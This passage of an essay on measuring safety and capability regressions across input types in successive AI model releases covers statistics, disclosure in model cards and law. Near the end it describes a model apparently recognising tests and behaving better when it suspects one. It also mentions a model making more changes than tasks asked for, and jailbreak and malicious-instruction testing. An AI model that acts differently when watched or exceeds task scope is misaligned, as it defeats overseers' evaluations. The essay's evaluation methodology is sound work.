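If so, recent Flash models may have so few violations on the image test that it can't show further improvement, whereas the text test still could. In that case, the zeros don't show that image safety is falling behind. But a score near zero on one set of image prompts doesn't rule out failures on harder ones.

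The choice of prompts may also matter more than the input type. In the final Gemini 2.5 Flash results, the text and multilingual rows differ by 7.2 points, although both tests use text. The text and image rows differ by only 4.2 points. Unless the text and image tests contain the same requests, even full violation rates wouldn't show which input type is safer.

### What the cards leave out

Readers can't tell which changes are real without knowing the number of prompts. At violation rates near 10%, a test with 500 prompts could reliably detect only changes of more than about 3.7 points, and most of the later changes on text and images would be indistinguishable from noise. With 5,000 prompts, the threshold would be about 1.2 points, and most of the larger changes would exceed it. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt could lower both thresholds, but Google publishes neither those comparisons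 nor any error bars. It does say it expects the automated results to vary.

Each row also combines all the policies into one number, so an extra violation counts the same whether the model wrote a suggestive scene for a historical novel or gave instructions for hurting someone. Google's label "non-egregious" is meant to address this, but the cards don't define it or give a count for each kind of harm.

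The image row is also ambiguous because the cards don't state whether the danger is in the picture, the typed question or only the combination of the two. Li and colleagues found that open models refuse harmful words in a picture more often than harmful scenes, so a developer could improve its image score by changing the mix of prompts without changing the model.

None of the safety tables has a row for audio, video or very long inputs, although all of these models accept them. The capability tables cover more input types. Google's card for Gemini 3.7 Flash describes new support for video understanding and reports a score of 85.4% on LVBench, a test with long videos. It also reports 97.0% on Google's version of the long-input test MRCR, up from 91.8% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, but gives no violation rate for video or long inputs.

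Google may still have tested these input types. The Gemini 2.5 Flash card says that the assurance evaluations cover risks specific to each input type, and it refers readers to a technical report for more details about the models. But the cards alone don't show whether Gemini would also refuse a request it refuses as text if someone spoke it, showed it in a video or placed it near the end of a million-token document.

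## How to detect and report losses across input types

A developer can use ordinary tests to avoid most of the gaps in Google's model cards and the research papers, but has to plan those tests before training begins because some of the evidence can't be recovered later.

### A test procedure

1. Freeze the earlier checkpoint, together with its tokenizer, image settings, system prompt and safety filters, and keep it in working order. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the scores for older models may come from later versions of those models, so a gap between two columns may not match what changed at launch. Filters matter as well. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 on FrontierBench, a set of science and engineering tasks, safety classifiers stepped in on 26% of the trials and handed requests to Opus 4.8, so the score partly belongs to another model.
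2. Test every input type after every training stage. For each one, measure capability, violations and over-refusal.
3. Hold the prompts, the grading and the thinking budget fixed. Opus 5 got its best score on the main set of FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, at medium effort. At the highest settings it made more changes than the tasks asked for, and a short instruction to stay within scope recovered most of the loss. If a model sets its own thinking time, record how many tokens it uses, since that was one of the open questions in the MRCR dispute.
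4. Put the same questions to the model in several input types: typed, printed in a picture, read aloud, shown in a video and placed inside a long document.
5. Repeat the tests, and where possible the training, with different random seeds.

The fourth step separates a loss in one input type from a loss of the underlying skill. If accuracy falls from 80% to 79% on typed questions and from 75% to 70% on the same questions shown as pictures, about four of the five points lost on pictures are specific to that input type.

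Such a comparison needs controls. Colasurdo and colleagues asked Janus-Pro 28 yes/no questions about images, and it answered all of them correctly in English but only 53.6% in Welsh. When they replaced each image with an English sentence, the Welsh score was still 53.6%, so the test had measured whether the model could follow a question in Welsh rather than whether it could use Welsh to understand a picture. When questions are presented as speech or pictures, the simplest control is to have the model transcribe the question first. Zhang and colleagues controlled for the number of frames by copying a still image to imitate a video.

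Anthropic averages most of Opus 5's capability scores over five trials, which reduces the noise from randomly sampled answers but not from training. When Colasurdo and colleagues repeated the anime stage of their second sequence, the model's MMLU score ended at 44.9% instead of 44.0%. A difference that large could hide a small loss or be mistaken for one.

Colasurdo and colleagues describe their single-run results as a failure to detect forgetting, not proof that none occurred. They suggest a graded control, which would show how small a loss the tests can detect. A developer could damage copies of a model by increasing amounts and find where the scores begin to change. The developer should also check that the training stage changed the model enough for a finding of no loss to be informative.

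### Answers lost and answers gained

An average score can stay the same while many individual answers change. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared text models question by question before and after training. They counted the answers lost (right before, wrong after) and the answers gained (wrong before, right after). They argue that a model that forgets one US president doesn't make up for it by learning another, because facts are not interchangeable.

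Some of these changes come from guessing. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among k options. Random picks are wrong k − 1 times for every time they are right. If a is the share of right answers, lucky guesses therefore account for (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all questions, and the share that the model knows is

a − (1 − a)/(k − 1) = (ka − 1)/(k − 1).

This is the correction that Colasurdo and colleagues applied to MMLU. An answer can also be lost by chance alone, if a lucky guess before training is followed by a wrong answer afterwards. The expected share of such losses is

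(1 − a₁)/(k − 1) × (1 − a₂),

where a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies before and after. Harmon and colleagues subtract it from the observed share of lost answers and count anything below zero as zero. Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70% and the model gains no answers. Chance would account for 0.2/3 × 0.3 = 2% of the questions, which leaves a corrected loss of 8%. (The paper gives about 6%, which doesn't match its own formula.) The expected share of answers gained by chance is exactly the same, so the correction shrinks both counts equally.

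The table gives some of the results as percentages of all questions, after correction.

| Model and training | Known before | Lost | Gained | Known after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning | 54.5 | 10.8 | 11.4 | 55.1 |
| The same, culture questions | 79.1 | 25.3 | 3.9 | 46.2 |
| The same, maths questions | 30.5 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, few reasoning examples | 62.1 | 7.7 | 9.1 | 63.5 |
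| INTELLECT-2 (32B), reinforcement learning | 79.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 79.2 |

(The rows don't always add up, because the correction for known answers works differently from the one for changes. On yes/no questions, a fall of one point in accuracy lowers the estimate of what the model knows by two points.)

Llama's average score rose by 0.6 points, which hid the loss of about a fifth of its earlier knowledge. It gained most in maths and did much worse on culture, a category with only two tasks, one on sports and one on film recommendations. The prompts may explain part of this, because the untuned model was given worked examples to show the answer format and the tuned model was not. The Qwen2.5 comparison doesn't have this problem, since both versions were already instruction-tuned, and a small rise in its average also hid much larger gains and losses.

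Some of the changes are also noise. Harmon and colleagues sampled answers with some randomness, so even an unchanged model would answer differently the second time. Training seems to have barely altered INTELLECT-2, yet it still lost 1.3% and gained 1.4%. A smaller model that is less sure of its answers would probably vary more. Running the frozen checkpoint twice and counting the differences would measure this noise directly.

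A model can start getting a question wrong after post-training without having lost the knowledge needed to answer it. Some models trained on code, for example, gave a number instead of the letter of an option, or put the answer inside a Python program. Someone therefore has to read a sample of the newly wrong answers. If the test has matched questions across input types, it also helps to check whether the model now fails the same question in every type or in only one.

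### How many questions a test needs

After 8-frame video training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 925 of MMStar's 1,500 questions correctly, down from 931, a drop of 0.4 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues didn't report individual answers, but the model could, for example, have got 66 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly and 60 right that it had previously missed.

McNemar's test, the standard method for paired right-or-wrong answers, uses only the 126 that changed. If training had no overall effect, each change would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a coin toss. The standard error of the difference between losses and gains would then be √126, or about 11 items. The actual difference is 6. With b for losses and c for gains, *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the test statistic as

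χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

The test statistic here is 25/126, or 0.2, and it would have to reach 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses an exact version of the test that calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly, which is safer when few answers change. It gives a probability of about 0.66 that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, so the fall can't be distinguished from chance. With 126 changes, the model would have to lose 75 answers and gain 51, a fall of 1.6 points, for the result to be significant.

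The correction for guessing would reduce both counts in this example to zero. If the model guessed afresh each time, chance would produce 73 losses, more than the 66 observed. The correction is probably too strict, because a model tested without randomness often repeats its guess. Developers should report the raw counts beside the corrected ones.

To plan a test, a developer has to choose the smallest fall worth detecting, δ, and the power, which is the chance of detecting a fall of that size. Miller builds a sample-size formula on the same two choices, and *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) uses 80% as its standard for adequate power. If d is the share of answers that change, the number of paired questions needed is roughly

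n ≈ 7.85 d/δ².

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. In the example, d is 126/1,500, or 0.084, so detecting a fall of one point takes about 6,600 questions. If the two checkpoints answered separate sets of questions, 2p(1 − p) would replace d, where p is the accuracy. At 62% accuracy, each checkpoint would then need about 37,000 questions. Pairing requires far fewer questions because most answers don't change between checkpoints. Even with pairing, a test the size of MMStar would reliably detect only falls of about 2.1 points or more.

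Testing more cells also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent cells, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Dividing the significance threshold by 20 brings this below 5%, but each cell then needs about 12,500 paired questions instead of 6,600. It takes fewer questions to name a few decisive cells in advance and retest any alarm in the others on fresh questions.

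### A tolerance margin fixed in advance

A developer that reports only statistically significant losses has an incentive to run small tests, since a small enough test will rarely find one. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did worse than its predecessor on hateful requests with images, and called the regression "not statistically significant". That means the regression could be due to chance, but it doesn't show that the regression is small.

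With a tolerance margin, the developer has to show that any loss is acceptably small, instead of assuming there is no loss until a test detects one. The developer decides before training how large a loss it will accept, and an input type passes only if the whole 95% interval for the change stays within that limit. In the MMStar example, the change is −0.4 points and its standard error is 11.2/1,500, or 0.75 points, so the interval runs from −1.9 to +1.1. The model passes with a two-point margin, but the result is undecided with a one-point margin, in which case the developer has to test more questions. If the true change were zero, about 6,600 paired questions would give an 80% chance of passing with the one-point margin.

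The developer has to set the margin, meaning the largest loss it will accept, before testing, because almost any result can pass if the margin is set afterwards. For safety tests, the margin should also be tighter where the starting violation rate is low. For the most serious requests, the only sensible margin may be zero, but even if a model commits no violations in 300 prompts, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 1%.

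### What developers disclose

GPT-6 Astra accepts text and images, according to OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra*. The model's system card includes a separate test of forbidden requests that combine text and images. OpenAI reports the share of safe answers, which is more useful than reporting only differences, as Google's tables do. OpenAI also used these image tests for the earlier GPT-5.2. But because each request combines text and images, the results can't show whether the model would have refused the same request as plain text.

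OpenAI also reports some losses alongside the earlier model's score. On cybersecurity requests taken from real chats, the safety score fell from 0.983 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.957 for GPT-6 Sol. If the score is the share of safe answers, the unsafe share more than doubled. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* indexes separate cards for its image generator and for GPT-Live, so a reader who wants to compare input types across products has to combine information from several documents.

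Anthropic's card for Opus 5 covers capability by input type fairly well, with separate sections for multimodal and long-context tests. Opus 5 scored 59.4 on SWE-bench Multimodal, where the programming problems include screenshots and design sketches, up from 38.4 for Opus 4.8. On SWE-bench Pro, the score rose from 69.2 to 79.2. The safety sections divide results by subject and by whether a conversation has one turn or several, but there is no section for harmful requests in images or very long documents.

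Google has tried something like a regression test for an image-generation model. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026), the prompts for human raters include "regression sets" based on popular uses of two earlier models. These prompts reflect what people do with a model, which is hard to say of many benchmarks. But Google gives no separate score for these sets and doesn't say how large a loss would count as noticeable.

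Reports on open models sometimes give more detail about capability changes than the Claude, GPT and Gemini cards, which compare finished models. Moonshot AI published Kimi K2.5's text scores before and after a single stage of visual training, and the LLaVA-OneVision team published scores for both of its checkpoints. Open weights also let outsiders run safety tests that a developer has left out, as Li and colleagues did when they gave ten models the same requests as typed text and inside images.

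### What the law requires

Anthropic's compliance framework covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, neither of which requires developers to report losses by input type.

California's act requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report must list the types of output the model supports, but it need not list the types of input. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars of damage. If a model began to answer hateful requests given as images, the harm would be far below that threshold.

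The EU code is voluntary, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its documentation form asks for the input types a model accepts and the maximum size of each. The form is for regulators, who can request it, and for companies that build on the model, not for the public. For the most capable models, the code calls for rigorous evaluations of systemic risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and it treats large enough samples and statistical power as signs of a sound evaluation. A developer that followed this guidance would already have the methods to detect regressions across input types, but the code doesn't require it to apply them to ordinary refusals or to compare each model with the previous one.

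### A one-page report

One page has room for three rows per input type: ordinary questions, harmful requests, and harmless requests that sound risky. The figures below are invented, except for the MMStar scores in the first row.

| Input type and test | Items | Before → after (%) | Items worse / better | Change (95% interval) | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image, questions answered correctly | 1,500 | 62.1 → 61.7 | 66 / 60 | −0.4 (−1.9 to +1.1) | 2.0 | Pass |
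| One image, violations | 2,000 | 3.0 → 4.5 | 50 / 20 | +1.5 (+0.7 to +2.3) | 0.5 | Fail |
| One image, over-refusals | 1,000 | 12.0 → 11.0 | 30 / 40 | −1.0 (−2.6 to +0.6) | 2.0 | Pass |
| Speech, questions answered correctly | 600 | 55.0 → 54.0 | 45 / 39 | −1.0 (−4.0 to +2.0) | 2.0 | Undecided |
| Video, violations | – | – | – | – | 0.5 | Not tested |

The violations row fails because even the low end of its interval exceeds the margin. The speech score fell by only one point, but with 600 questions the true loss could be four, which is why the table includes the number of items. The last row has no results, but it stays in the table so readers can see what the developer skipped.

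In a few lines above the table, the developer should state the two checkpoints and the training between them, the thinking budget, the number of training runs, whether safety filters were on, and the date it set the margins. If the rows use matched questions, the developer should say so, because readers can compare input types only if they know the questions match.

### Objections

All this testing costs money. Eighteen rows with 6,600 items each require about 119,000 answers per checkpoint, and some of them involve an hour of video or a million tokens of text. But the frozen checkpoint has to answer only once, and a developer can screen each stage with a smaller set and save the full test for the release candidate. Developers already test during training. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots of a model for catastrophic risks before release, and Google runs safety evaluations throughout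 training. Few developers could afford to repeat the training itself for their largest model. They could more realistically repeat the stage on a smaller model, but it may not behave the same way.

Developers could also game the table by training on the test questions, choosing easy prompts or setting generous margins. An outside evaluator who holds some of the prompts and a dated copy of the margins would make this harder. OpenAI already does part of this for jailbreaks. Half the prompts in its fixed tests of GPT-6 Astra came from an attacker model that it had not used to produce training data. But to test GPT-5.2's resistance to malicious instructions in emails and tool calls, OpenAI used data split off from the training set, and it acknowledged that the results didn't show how the model would handle new attacks.

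A model that recognises a test and behaves better because of it is harder to guard against. In simulated coding work, OpenAI found signs of such awareness in 8.8% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, up from 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A better safety score could partly reflect that increase. One check is to compare two models only on items where neither wrote that it suspected a test. When OpenAI did something similar for GPT-6 Sol, the model still had about 37% fewer serious flags than its predecessor, compared with 36% fewer on all tasks. This check misses any suspicion that a model doesn't write down.

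Commercial secrecy is a fair reason to withhold the results of individual training stages, which could reveal the order of a developer's recipe. But competitors can already query released models, so secrecy is a poor reason to withhold a comparison between two of them. Developers can also publish the counts while keeping the prompts private. The Ukrainian grammar study released all 19 models' scores on every item, so anyone can recompute its results without running a model. A developer could release the same data with the items numbered and their text left out.

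Finally, benchmarks become less informative as models approach the maximum score. OpenAI replaced its standard safety tests with harder ones because recent models had nearly perfect scores on the old ones, and it dropped two tests of malicious instructions for the same reason. A test on which every model scores 99% can't be used to rank them, but it is worth keeping because a lower score can still reveal a loss. If a developer retires a test, it should run the old and new versions side by side for at least one release. OpenAI did part of this in September 2026, when it updated some of its alignment tests and reran GPT-6 Astra on the new versions.
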